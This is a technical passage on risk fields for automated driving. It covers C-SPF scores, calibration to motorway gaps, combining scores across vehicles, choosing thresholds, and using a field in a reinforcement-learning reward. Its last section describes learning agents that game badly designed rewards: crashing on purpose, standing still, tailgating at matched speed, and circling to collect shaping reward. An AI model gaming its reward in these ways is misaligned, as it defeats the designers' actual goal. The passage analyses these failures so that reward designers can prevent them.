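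Another problem is which points to measure D between. The paper uses the vehicles' coordinates, and the sideways threshold d\* only makes sense for distances between centres. But two cars' bumpers touch before their centres would meet. The lead car is 24.5 m away when measured between centres, and scores 0.65 instead of 0.75. If the third car drifts towards the ego car at 0.5 m/s, their sides touch after 3 s, but their centres would take 6.6 s to meet, which gives a score of 0.46 instead of 0.85.

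The cut-in used earlier to test two-dimensional TTC shows a related weakness. A car 20 m ahead in the next lane, driving at 20 m/s, moves into the ego car's lane. The collision scores below use distances between the cars' centres.

| Sideways speed | Two-dimensional TTC | Collision score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 4.0 s | 0.65 |
| 0.35 m/s | 4.3 s | 0.49 |
| 0.26 m/s | 5.8 s | 0.03 |
| 0.25 m/s | Infinite | 0.01 |

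The collision score changes gradually where two-dimensional TTC jumps to infinity. But the score is nearly zero at 0.26 m/s, even though the cars are on course for a sideswipe. Their centres never come closer than 2.0 m, and the formula ignores the cars' length, a limitation that Zuo and colleagues acknowledge.

### Fitting the closeness field to the gaps drivers keep

The closeness field needs no crash data. Zuo and colleagues fitted it to highD, a set of drone recordings of more than 110,500 vehicles at six places on German motorways. They adapted a method that Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring vehicle spacing in urban traffic from trajectory data*, developed for city junctions. It assumes that other vehicles rarely appear in places where drivers do not tolerate them. Tolerance is 1 minus the closeness score, and the fit works as follows:

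1. Sort the recordings into bands by the ego vehicle's speed, each 1 m/s wide.
2. Pick trial values of γ and β, calculate the tolerance for every recorded gap, and multiply all the tolerances together. The product L is high if few vehicles were in places with a high closeness score.
3. Choose the β that makes L as large as possible.
4. Choose the γ at which L starts to fall rapidly, which is where the second derivative of ln L with respect to γ is most negative.
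5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle.

Step 4 sets γ by finding the distance at which a growing field begins to take in many vehicles. The usual method would be to maximise L for γ as well, but Jiao, van Cranenburgh and colleagues explain in *Probabilistic representation of driver space and its inference from trajectory data* that this would shrink the field to nothing. If γ is close to zero, the closeness score is zero everywhere, every tolerance is 1, and L has its highest possible value. The rule in step 4 is a sensible way to find the edge of an empty area, but it can't show why the area is empty.

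Zuo and colleagues ran the fit 20 times in each speed band, each time on a random 85% of the vehicles, and averaged the results. They had too little data below 3 m/s and above 42 m/s (151 km/h), so the formulas for γx and βx extrapolate at those speeds. All the recordings come from calm, sunny days, so the field does not reflect the larger gaps that drivers may want in rain or at night.

The fitted gap γx is 10.6 m at 15 m/s, 12.7 m at 25 m/s and 15.0 m at 35 m/s. These gaps correspond to headways of 0.71, 0.51 and 0.43 s. The field therefore allows shorter headways in faster traffic, and all three are far below the commonly recommended 2 s.

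### Whether rare gaps feel risky

The fit measures how rare a gap is and treats rarity as discomfort. The two are surely related. Jiao and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers became uncomfortable as another vehicle came closer. But road layout and traffic conditions can also make a gap rare.

Lane geometry is the most obvious alternative explanation for the sideways result. If two cars 1.8 m wide drive in the middle of neighbouring lanes 3.75 m wide, the gap between them is 1.95 m. Much smaller gaps will be rare if drivers stay near the middle of their lanes, whether or not they mind having a car beside them. The fitted γy also barely changes with speed, which lane geometry would produce, whereas discomfort ought to increase with speed. Zuo and colleagues themselves cite earlier research that links speed to the sideways distance between vehicles.

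Jiao and colleagues found direct evidence of this effect. At junctions in Athens, most of them between single-lane roads, the fitted spacing across the direction of relative motion was about 3 m, roughly the width of the road. The same method gave a larger spacing at a two-lane junction in the United States. They point out that nobody knows the true spacing at which drivers become uncomfortable. Repeating the fit on random samples can therefore show that the method gives consistent results, but cannot confirm that those results are correct.

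In lanes 3 m wide, as in some roadworks, the same two cars would be 1.2 m apart and would score 0.66 the whole time they were side by side. A field fitted to traffic in those lanes would probably have a smaller γy and give the same gap a lower score. But a passenger would react to the 1.2 m gap in the same way, whichever road the engineers used to calibrate the field.

The gaps drivers keep to the car ahead also reflect more than comfort. In *On some experimental features of car-following behavior and how to model them*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2015) had 25 cars follow one another on an open road. The length of the line could differ significantly at essentially the same average speed. They propose that this happens because, within certain ranges, drivers are insensitive to changes in the gap when the cars' speeds are similar. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following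 behaviors* (2025) reports that drivers preferred a smaller gap to the car ahead when another vehicle was tailgating them. The fit would count such a gap as one the driver tolerates, even if the driver felt pressured into it.

A common gap can also be unsafe. If the lead car and the ego car both drove at 25 m/s, 20 m apart, the closeness score would be 0.02 and the collision score zero. But with a reaction time of 1 s and both cars braking equally hard, PICUD is −5 m, so the ego car would hit the lead car if the lead car braked to a stop. The C-SPF scores this situation as almost free of risk because so many drivers accept it. Such a score may be right for predicting what passengers will tolerate, but it is wrong for a system that should warn them of danger they have got used to.

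A better test of the assumption would compare the observed gaps with those that would occur if drivers ignored one another. For example, an engineer could pair cars that passed the same point in neighbouring lanes at different times and calculate how far apart they would have been side by side. If cars that really were side by side kept further apart than these imaginary pairs, the difference would be due to drivers avoiding each other and not to the lanes.

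The closeness field also leaves out some things that affect comfort. The only speed it uses is the ego car's. *Personal space of autonomous car's passengers sitting in the driver's seat* (2018) describes experiments in which a pedestrian unexpectedly crossed in front of a car. The faster the pedestrian moved, the larger the space around the car that drivers defended by braking. The C-SPF formula gives a car 5 m behind the same score as a car 5 m ahead, although the ego driver can control only the gap in front.

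### Fitting to actions and asking people

A field can also be fitted to drivers' actions. Jensen, Luster and colleagues, in *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields*, assume that a driver looks a fixed time ahead and considers where each possible combination of steering and acceleration would lead. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to

exp(−risk − effort)

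where risk is the value of the field at the future state, and effort increases with harder steering, braking or acceleration. The fit finds the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. For fields that are weighted sums, this is a convex problem, which means that a program can find the best solution without getting stuck in a worse one.

This method compares each action with the other available actions, so it does not count a place as avoided merely because the road made it hard to reach. However, the weights also reflect the driver's wish to stay in lane and keep the target speed. The six students in the experiment drove one-handed at night in a simulator, with tyres as obstacles and no other traffic, so the results can't be used to define a field for moving vehicles.

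The most direct way to measure perceived risk is to ask people. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, showed 2,164 people short video clips of an automated car on a motorway and asked them to rate the most dangerous moment in each. They used the 141,628 ratings to reconstruct how perceived risk rose and fell during 105 events, then trained a neural network to predict it from the vehicles' motion. The network relied more on signs of conflict with another vehicle while the risk was rising, and more on signs of stability while it was falling.

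The DRF and the C-SPF give the same score for the same positions, speeds and steering angle, whether the situation is getting worse or has just been resolved. If people perceive different levels of risk in these two cases, a field without memory cannot reproduce the difference. The evidence that they do is inconclusive, because the reconstruction assumed that perceived risk rises quickly and falls more slowly. For that assumption, He and colleagues relied on continuous ratings from 25 people in a driving simulator.

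Perceived risk also depends on the driver. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers' belief in their own ability to take over was among the strongest predictors of how risky a takeover felt, and trust was also a factor. The DRF can allow for some of these differences by giving each driver a different threshold and ridge, while the published C-SPF uses the same constants for everyone.

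## Combining vehicles, setting parameters and choosing a threshold

Most of the formulas so far score one surrounding vehicle at a time. A warning system needs one number for the whole scene and a threshold to compare it with. Mistakes in combining the scores or choosing the threshold can make a field useless for warnings even if its formula is sound.

### From several vehicles to one number

Suppose three surrounding vehicles each pose a risk of 0.4. A designer can add the risks, take the largest, or treat them as probabilities and calculate the chance of at least one collision. If the risks are independent, the chance of no collision is 0.6³ = 0.216, so the chance of at least one is 0.784.

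| Rule | One vehicle at 0.4 | Three at 0.4 | Ten at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| At least one, if independent | 0.4 | 0.784 | 0.40 |
| C-SPF collision field, as printed | 0.4 | −0.8 | −8.5 |

The sum can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. It also tends to raise false alarms in dense traffic, where ten cars at 0.05 score higher than one car at 0.4. The independence rule has a milder form of the same problem, since it gives the ten cars a combined risk of 0.40. That is correct if each car really has a 5% chance of hitting the ego car, but in many potential fields 0.05 is just the tail of a Gaussian, and combining ten such values produces a false alarm.

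Taking the maximum avoids this because it uses only the highest vehicle score. In the motorway scene, the third car occupies the space the ego car would need if the lead car braked, but it doesn't change the maximum as long as its score is lower than the lead car's.

Zuo and colleagues intend the independence rule for both fields of the C-SPF. They print it correctly for closeness, as 1 minus the product of the (1 − risk) terms, but for the collision field they print a sum instead of the product. For three vehicles with a risk of 0.4 each, the printed formula gives 1 − (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) = −0.8. Each additional vehicle with zero risk lowers the score by 1. The two formulas agree when there is only one surrounding vehicle, so a test with one vehicle would not reveal the error.

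Independence is doubtful because drivers react to each other. *REACT* includes a recorded case in which a lead car slows suddenly and the two cars behind it slow in turn. The ego car's risks of hitting the car ahead and of being hit from behind then have the same cause. If one event would trigger all three collisions in the example, the chance of at least one is only 0.4. Dependence can also raise the combined probability. If drivers on both sides of the ego car want the gap in front of it, one moving in will usually keep the other out. If it always did, two such cut-ins with a probability of 0.4 each would have a combined probability of 0.8, compared with 0.64 under independence.

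The chance of at least one of the three events lies between 0.4 and 1, and we can't narrow that range without knowing how the events are linked. For a better estimate, we need to predict how the whole scene could develop, with the vehicles responding to each other, and count how many of the predictions contain a collision.

Expected losses are easier to combine, because they can be added even when the events are linked. Summing them is therefore reasonable for a field measured in joules, such as the PDRF, provided each term is a probability times an energy. The total will be too high, though, if the designer calculates each probability as though the other vehicles were not there, because it will then include crashes that an earlier crash would have prevented.

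Some designs also combine field values from different places on the road. *REACT* adds the vehicles' fields at each cell of a grid around the ego car, then averages over the grid. Averaging discards most of the information about distance, because a vehicle's field has nearly the same average wherever the vehicle is within the grid. Moving the lead car from 20 m ahead to 5 m ahead would barely change the score. Enlarging the grid lowers the score, because most of the new cells are empty.

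*A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026) extends the Driver's Risk Field to vehicles behind the ego car. It multiplies each follower's field by the cost of hitting the ego car and adds the result to the ego car's score. The total therefore includes danger from tailgaters, which the ego driver can do little about. Keeping the two parts of the score separate would let a warning system treat them differently.

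### Where the parameters come from

Designers have fitted fields to the gaps drivers keep, crash records, braking, people's ratings and established measures. Some have instead chosen the parameter values without fitting them.

Only crash records can show how often a given score ends in a crash, and how bad the crash is. Arun, Haque and colleagues (2023), in *A physics-informed road user safety field theory for traffic safety assessments*, report that their field estimated crash frequency and severity more accurately than the usual conflict indicators. They also warn that the relationship between conflicts and crashes depends on context, and Zuo and colleagues add that it can differ even between sections of the same highway. Crash records also rarely show where each car was in the seconds before impact, so they are of little help in choosing the field's shape.

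Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events more extreme than any on record, so it can partly make up for the shortage of crashes. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how researchers fit a distribution to the most dangerous values of a measure and extrapolate to the point of collision. Anis and colleagues did this with two-dimensional TTC on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. TTC is zero at a collision, but many risk fields have no single value that marks one. With the Gaussian used earlier (σx = 20 m, σy = 2 m), two cars score 0.97 when touching bumper to bumper but 0.67 when touching side to side. A designer would have to resolve this difference before extrapolating.

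Braking data are plentiful, and they show how strongly drivers respond to a shrinking gap or a higher closing speed. They cannot be used to set the sideways scale, because drivers mostly respond to a car alongside by steering. A danger that the driver overlooked also appears in the data as no danger, because the driver did not brake for it.

People can compare the risk from a car ahead with the risk from a car alongside, so their ratings can help set the relative weight of the two directions. According to Zuo and colleagues, Song and others trained a model in 2024 on risk levels that people had assigned to videos of lane changes. But ratings cannot set the absolute scale of risk, because nobody can tell from a video whether the chance of a crash was one in ten thousand or one in a million.

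*Spatial-temporal risk field-based coupled dynamic-static driving risk assessment and trajectory planning* uses an established measure to set its limits. For each trial set of parameters, the fit works as follows:

1. Score 30 scenes with a TTC below 3 s. The lowest score becomes the upper limit of acceptable risk.
2. Score 100 safe scenes. The average becomes the ideal level, and the lower limit is as far below it as the upper limit is above it.
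3. Score 200 scenes just after a driver has changed lanes, braked sharply or accelerated sharply. Measure how far the scores fall outside the limits.

The parameters are chosen to minimize this last error, on the theory that drivers act to bring risk back to a level they accept. The final limits are 1.2 and 4, which puts the average safe scene at 2.6. The lowest of 30 scores is an unreliable choice because a single mislabelled scene could set it. Labelling by TTC also counts a tailgater as safe if both cars are travelling at the same speed. Halving the strength of the whole field would halve the error without improving anything, so the result depends on how far the program is allowed to weaken the field.

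Experts choose the remaining parameters by judgement. Zuo and colleagues picked the exponents of their collision score by hand. Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, argues that weights should come from traffic rules, vehicle limits and accident statistics. Liu would give TTC and distance more weight in dense traffic, and lane position and comfort more weight when no conflict is near. That is sensible within any one scene, but if the weights change with the situation, the same score means different things in different situations. Expert judgement is most useful for ruling out absurd behaviour, such as a score that rises when the lead car pulls away.

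The sideways parameters are the hardest to set because all of these sources are weakest for them. Zuo and colleagues note that dangerous sideways events are even rarer than crashes and near misses in general. Cars that keep to their lanes also provide few examples of small side gaps. An error of a few centimetres matters much more at 1.5 m than at 20 m.

### Units and scaling

A score in joules has a physical meaning only if the threshold is in joules too. *REACT* plots its risk in joules but sets its thresholds at 0.3 and 0.7. Its formula gives a 1,500 kg car at 20 km/h a field of about 23,000 J at the car's own position. The formulas are normalised only by dividing by the number of grid cells, so anyone implementing the method has to work out the missing scale factor.

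Tan and colleagues' scores lie between 0 and 1, but they are not crash probabilities. Tan and colleagues divide each vehicle's field by its own highest value, so a car closing fast and a car pulling away both peak at 1. The field also rises to infinity at the vehicle's centre, so the highest value depends on how close the nearest grid point is. They then plot the share of the map where the field exceeds each value. If the field exceeds 0.5 in 12 of 100 cells, the curve is at 0.12 for that value. Adding 100 empty cells would lower it to 0.06. They limit the size of the map for this reason, but the curve still measures a share of road area.

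Arbitrary units are harmless when ranking single vehicles, because rescaling the scores, for example by squaring them, leaves the order unchanged. When scores are added to compare whole scenes, however, rescaling can change which scene counts as more dangerous. Three vehicles at 0.4 add up to 1.2, which is more than one vehicle at 0.9, but after squaring, the three add up to 0.48 and the single vehicle scores 0.81.

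### Choosing a threshold

A threshold only works in traffic similar to that for which the designer set it. With the same Gaussian, a car 20 m ahead scores 0.47 at any speed. A threshold that triggers a reasonable warning at 25 m/s, where the headway is 0.8 s, would therefore also trigger a nuisance warning at 10 m/s, where the headway is 2 s.

The problem is worse for a field based on the vehicles' own speed. *REACT*'s road tests were at 15 to 25 km/h. Going from 20 to 90 km/h multiplies a vehicle's kinetic energy by 20. The field also gets longer in proportion to speed, so its average over a large enough grid would grow about 90 times. A threshold that worked in those tests would probably be exceeded constantly on a motorway.

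One way to choose a threshold is to start from the number of false alarms drivers will tolerate. An hour contains 1,200 periods of 3 s, so allowing one false alarm an hour means flagging fewer than 0.1% of ordinary periods. The spatial-temporal field, with its limit of 4, flagged 14.9% of nearly 8,000 three-second samples of cars joining or leaving an expressway. A warning system with that limit would give about 180 alarms an hour in similar traffic. The limit may still suit its purpose of keeping a path planner away from risky places.

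The engineer then has to check how many known near-crashes the threshold misses on roads not used in the fitting. The spatial-temporal field had a similar error on two other stretches of expressway. All four stretches had a limit of 80 km/h, so this is little evidence about faster roads.

Rules that adjust the threshold during driving also need checking. *REACT* reports the level as "Safe" whenever the driver is braking fully, whatever the risk. It also raises its lower threshold when the other vehicle is faster, which delays the warning about a car approaching quickly from behind.

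### Checking sensitivity

A sensitivity check shows how much the alarms depend on parameters that nobody knows exactly. It needs a fixed set of scenes, including ordinary traffic, dense traffic and near-crashes.

1. Raise and lower each parameter by 10%, or by its actual uncertainty if that is larger.
2. Change parameters in pairs as well, since one can hide the effect of another.
3. Record which scenes raise an alarm and how early, as well as the total. The total can stay the same while the scenes behind it change.
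4. Do the same for the threshold, the grid spacing and the maximum range.

In the motorway scene, raising the C-SPF's sideways distance γy by 10% increases the third car's closeness score from 0.28 to 0.46, above the threshold of 0.37. Lowering it by 10% reduces the score to 0.12. The same changes to the lengthwise distance γx leave the lead car's score below 0.06. More of the calibration effort should therefore go into γy.

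The spatial-temporal field's alarms barely changed when its acceleration constant varied by 10%. That variation changes the field by only 1.4% directly ahead of a vehicle accelerating at 1 m/s², but by about 9% directly behind one braking at 6 m/s². A check on ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence of how sensitive the alarms are during emergency braking, when the constant matters most.

### Sensor error and computing time

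Position errors grow when a program turns positions into speeds. At 30 frames a second, an error of 5 cm in one frame changes the calculated speed by 1.5 m/s, and the error in acceleration is larger still. Smoothing helps, but in live use it also makes the program slower to detect that the lead car is braking.

Tan and colleagues deal with sensor error and delay by drawing random accelerations around the measured one and averaging the resulting risk. Over their interval of 0.1 s, an error of 3 m/s² changes a car's predicted position by only 1.5 cm, so the method does not cover larger errors in position. An engineer can test the effect of larger errors by adding realistic ones to recorded positions and counting how many alarms appear or disappear.

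Wu and colleagues describe potential fields as more robust than simpler measures but demanding to compute. Most of the computation goes into mapping the field across the road. Covering 100 m of a road 12 m wide with cells of 0.5 m takes 4,800 cells, so ten vehicles require 48,000 calculations. Scoring only the ego car's position takes ten calculations, which is often enough for a warning system, but a planner needs the map to compare paths.

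| System | Time per cycle | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| *REACT* | 35–50 ms | Computer in the test car |
| Spatial-temporal field, risk map only | 25–53 ms | MATLAB, Intel i5 processor |
| Spatial-temporal field, with path planning | 67–91 ms | MATLAB, Intel i5 processor |

At 25 m/s, a car travels 2.3 m in 91 ms. Halving the cell size would quadruple the number of cells and probably push the spatial-temporal planner past its 100 ms target.

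### A checklist of faults

In *Risk Estimation for Vehicles and Road Sections*, Zuo, Bian and colleagues multiply the field's force by relative velocity, so the risk score is zero for any two cars at equal speeds, even if they are close together. They also give distant vehicles less weight, which reduces but does not remove the jump in the score when a vehicle comes into range. A weight that fell to zero at the limit of the range would remove the jump.

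| What shows | Likely cause | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Constant alarms in dense traffic | Many small scores added together, or a threshold set in light traffic | Add ten distant cars at a steady speed |
| Silence in close following | Closing speed multiplies the whole score | Two cars at 30 m/s, 5 m apart |
| A jump when a vehicle enters range | The field is cut off before it reaches zero | Move a car slowly across the limit |
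| A lower score after adding a harmless car | A sum in place of a product | Add a car with zero risk |
| No change as a car gets closer | Averaging over the whole map | Move the lead car from 20 m to 5 m |
| A different score on a finer grid | Adding up grid points, or dividing by the highest one | Halve the grid spacing |
| Constant alarms beside other cars in roadworks | A sideways scale fitted to wider lanes | Two cars side by side in 3 m lanes |
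| Alarms that flicker on and off | Noisy speed or acceleration | Replay a steady scene with added errors |

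## Putting a risk field into a reward function

A learning agent adds up its rewards over a whole drive, so a small field penalty at every step can total more than the penalty for a crash. How the field enters the reward therefore matters as much as the field's formula.

### Why a crash penalty alone teaches slowly

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that learns to drive. At each step it observes the state, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and chooses an action, such as braking. It then receives a number, the reward, and arrives in a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

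return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a crash penalty of 10 counts as 6.7 if the crash is 4 s away. Training consists of many episodes, each ending when the vehicle arrives, crashes or runs out of time.

An agent learns slowly from a penalty that it receives only at the crash. In Q-learning, a basic algorithm, the agent stores a value for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the value of the action it just took towards the reward plus γ times the best value in the next state. The first crash therefore changes only the value of the last action before impact. If the agent goes through each drive once, in order, the effect moves back one step per crash. With steps of 0.1 s, a mistake made 4 s before impact is 40 steps back, so the agent has to crash about 40 times in the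 same way before the value of that action changes.

Modern algorithms reuse their experience and need fewer crashes, but crashes still provide only a weak learning signal. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most moments contain no collision, so a program that learns to predict crashes mostly compares one of its own estimates with the next. The signal also fades as the agent improves, because a better driver has fewer crashes to learn from. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason methods that put a limit on crashes often fail to eliminate them.

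Liu adds a risk field to a reward that already has a crash penalty, to give the agent an earlier signal. In the motorway scene, the crash penalty would arrive only after 4 s, while a field can react to the first tenth of a second of braking.

### Penalty, shaping term or limit

In the formulas below, R is the original reward, U(s) is the field's value at the ego car in state s, and w is a weight. The agent goes from state s to state s′.

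| Use of the field | Formula |
|---|---|
| Penalty at each step | R′ = R − w·U(s′) |
| Shaping term | R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = −w·U |
| Limit on expected risk | Maximise the expected sum of γᵗR, while keeping the expected sum of γᵗU at or below a limit C |

The shaping potential Φ is high in good states, so a risk field must be negated to serve as Φ. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a paper on walking robots, distinguishes the first two uses. "Direct" shaping gives the agent the value of Φ as a reward at each step, while potential-based shaping rewards it for increasing Φ.

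Suppose the field at the ego car is 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 as it overtakes another car. With w = 1 and no discounting, the two terms are:

| Step | Change in the field | Penalty | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Total | | −1.0 | 0 |

If overtaking earns the agent 0.5 for faster progress, the penalty turns that gain into a net loss of 0.5, so the best policy is to stay behind. With the shaping term, overtaking is still worth 0.5 and remains the best policy. The shaping term changes only how fast the agent learns it.

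The total penalty also depends on the step length. At twenty steps a second instead of ten, it would be about 2.0 for the same manoeuvre, so changing the simulator's step length means rescaling the per-step penalty. The shaping terms would still add up to zero.

A limit on expected risk works like a penalty whose weight adjusts automatically. Hu and colleagues subtract λ times their risk score from the reward, and the program raises λ when the average risk is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. Their limit is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score gives 90% of the weight to the predicted cost and 10% to the uncertainty of the prediction. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy with a risk of 0 in half of all situations and 1 in the other half would meet it. If traffic is so dense that no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps growing until risk outweighs everything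 else in the reward.

### Why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved this result in 1999. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted shaping terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each state after the first appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only the ends remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

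The agent cannot affect Φ(s₀), because it has not acted yet. The other term vanishes if Φ is zero at the end of the episode, or if the drive never ends and Φ is bounded. Shaping then changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the order of the policies stays the same. Bahrpeyma (2026) adds in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, apart from rescaling the reward itself, no other kind of extra reward is guaranteed to preserve this order in every environment.

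The result was a response to experiments in which shaping had gone wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. If a designer rewarded a driving agent for every fall in the field but did not penalize the rises, the agent could repeatedly swerve towards a car and away again, gaining 0.6 each time. The full shaping term removes this gain because the penalty for moving towards the car equals the reward for moving away.

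*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) emphasises that the guarantee holds however bad the potential is. Even a field that gets stronger as the lead car pulls away would not change the best policy, although it would probably slow down training. The reason, given by Wiewiora in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, is that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with Φ added to its initial values, so the field acts as a first guess that experience then corrects.

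For the same reason, shaping cannot make the best policy safer. Suppose the agent closes up behind another car, where the field is 0.6, and stays there forever. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward for closing up is −0.594. Each later step then adds 0.99 × (−0.6) + 0.6 = +0.006, and the discounted sum of these later rewards is exactly 0.594. The total shaping reward for endless tailgating is therefore zero, while a step penalty would give a discounted total of −60.

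Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that these small bonuses can mislead a learner early in training by rewarding it for staying in a bad state or even moving into a slightly worse one. They also found that learning depends heavily on the starting values. They gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid a perfect potential, the true value of every square. It learned quickly with starting values of zero, but with starting values of 1 or −1 it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. To correct these problems, they add a constant to the potential in every state except the final ones.

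Bahrpeyma stresses that the theorem is about the best policy and does not predict what a neural network will have learned when training stops. Two agents with the same best policy can therefore drive differently after the same amount of training.

Three details in the program can also break the guarantee:

- The γ in the shaping term has to be the learner's own. Leaving it out is equivalent to adding a step penalty with a weight of (1 − γ)w, or a hundredth of w here.
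- The state has to include everything the field depends on. If the field reacts to the lead car's acceleration, the agent needs to observe that acceleration.
- If the field changes during training, the program must not mix versions when it reuses stored steps. Suppose recalibration doubles a field value from 0.4 to 0.8. Taking Φ(s) from the old field and Φ(s′) from the new one gives a car that stays where it is a penalty of 0.39 at every stored step, which no later step repays. Bahrpeyma notes that using the current field for both terms avoids this, although the learner then faces a slightly different problem after each change.

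### What happens at the end of an episode

Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which policy is best. In his example, an agent can finish in a state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the shaped reward is about 110 for the first state and 990 for the second, so the agent learns to choose the wrong one.

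The solution is to set Φ to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. Otherwise, an agent that is following another car closely when time runs out has a negative term left in its score, and it can raise that score by dropping back just before the end.

This makes the shaping term positive when the agent crashes. With w = 1, if the field is 0.9 just before impact and Φ is zero afterwards, the term for the crash step is 0 − (−0.9) = +0.9. It only offsets the negative shaping terms the agent received as it approached the crash. With a crash penalty of 10, the step still scores −9.1, but with w = 20 the shaping term is +18 and the step scores +8. The best policy is still the same, but a half-trained agent may learn from that step to favour crashing. Müller and Kudenko give a condition that prevents this for an agent whose starting values are zero, which is that the crash penalty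 has to be larger than w times the highest field value before a crash.

Some researchers deliberately break the rule that Φ must be zero in final states. Under that rule, every crash-free drive from the same starting point has the same shaping total, whether it was calm or full of near misses. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials in final states, giving up the guarantee so that shaping has a stronger effect on learning speed.

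### What driving papers call shaping

In driving research, "shaping" with a risk or potential field usually means adding a plain penalty at each step, which is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined 19 papers published by 2021 and were confident that 13 of them used some form of shaping, such as rewards for staying in the centre of the lane or keeping away from other cars. Of the 8 of these they looked at closely, none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy.

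*Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward that is a sum of fixed amounts, including −600 for hitting an obstacle and −200 for every step in which the car is in a risky position, such as close to the edge of the track. Wu and colleagues call the second penalty mild, but a step lasts 0.02 s, so three steps near the edge incur the same penalty as a crash. An episode also ends when the running total reaches −400 or 3,000, or when a risky event has lasted 5 s. Even from a total of 3,000, the penalty would bring the total down to −400 in 17 steps (0.34 s), so the 5 s limit can never take effect.

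Other papers use the field in ways that fit neither meaning. Hu and colleagues' method limits risk, although their title includes "risk-shaped". *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) averages the current reward with past ones and uses a risk field to give the current step more weight when danger is high. The same action in the same traffic can then earn different rewards, depending on what happened earlier in the drive.

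*ScenePilot* contains a true shaping term made from a repulsive field. Its potential is κ/d, where d is the distance to the nearest hostile vehicle and κ is a constant. The term helps train a program that predicts crashes, not one that drives. The potential is positive because the program outputs a risk, and the method afterwards adds κ/d back to recover the unshaped prediction.

As printed, though, the method restricts the network's output to between 0 and 1. The correct output is negative wherever the true risk is lower than κ/d, but the network can't produce negative values, so the recovered risk is never lower than κ/d. If κ were 1 m, the third car in the motorway scene, 3.3 m away centre to centre, could never have a recovered risk below 0.30. Removing these limits on the output would solve the problem.

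### How step penalties go wrong

Suppose the field penalty is 0.1 per step, an episode has 200 steps, and a crash adds a penalty of 10 and ends the episode. The total penalty is 20 for driving safely to the end and 10 for crashing immediately, so without discounting the best policy is to crash as soon as possible.

Discounting can hide this fault. With γ = 0.99, the 200 penalties add up to only 8.7, so safe driving gives the higher return. With γ = 0.995, they add up to 12.7, and crashing again gives the higher return. A designer who raises γ to make the agent more far-sighted could therefore make it crash on purpose.

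Hu and colleagues give a formula for a crash penalty that is large enough. Leaving out a term for their multiplier λ, it is

c = (r_max − r_min) / [γᴴ(1 − γ)] − r_max / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step, and H is the number of steps between a fatal mistake and the crash. It ensures that the best possible drive that ends in a crash scores no better than the worst possible safe one. With γ = 0.99 and step rewards between −0.1 and 0, the crash penalty has to be at least 10 if the crash is immediate, and 15 if it comes 40 steps after the mistake. If the agent can also earn up to 1 a step for progress, it has to be at least 64.

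An agent can also avoid the penalty by not driving. If progress earns 0.05 a step and the risk penalty in traffic is 0.1 a step, driving gives a net reward of -0.05 a step, while standing in an empty lay-by gives zero. A milder form of this behavior is common enough that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns of agents that follow other vehicles at low speed indefinitely. Rewarding every step without a collision, an option listed in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, does not help because a parked car also earns that reward.

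The agent will also exploit any flaw in the field. The PDRF is zero for two cars at equal speeds, so an agent could follow 5 m behind the lead car without a PDRF penalty by matching its speed. With the driving safety field, a vehicle's field grows with its speed, so the agent could lower its penalty by seeking out slow traffic.

### When the designer wants a different objective

Sometimes the original reward is wrong. If the cars in a simulator never brake hard, tailgating never causes a crash there, and the best policy under a crash penalty is to tailgate. Shaping would preserve that policy, but a step penalty can represent the danger the simulator leaves out.

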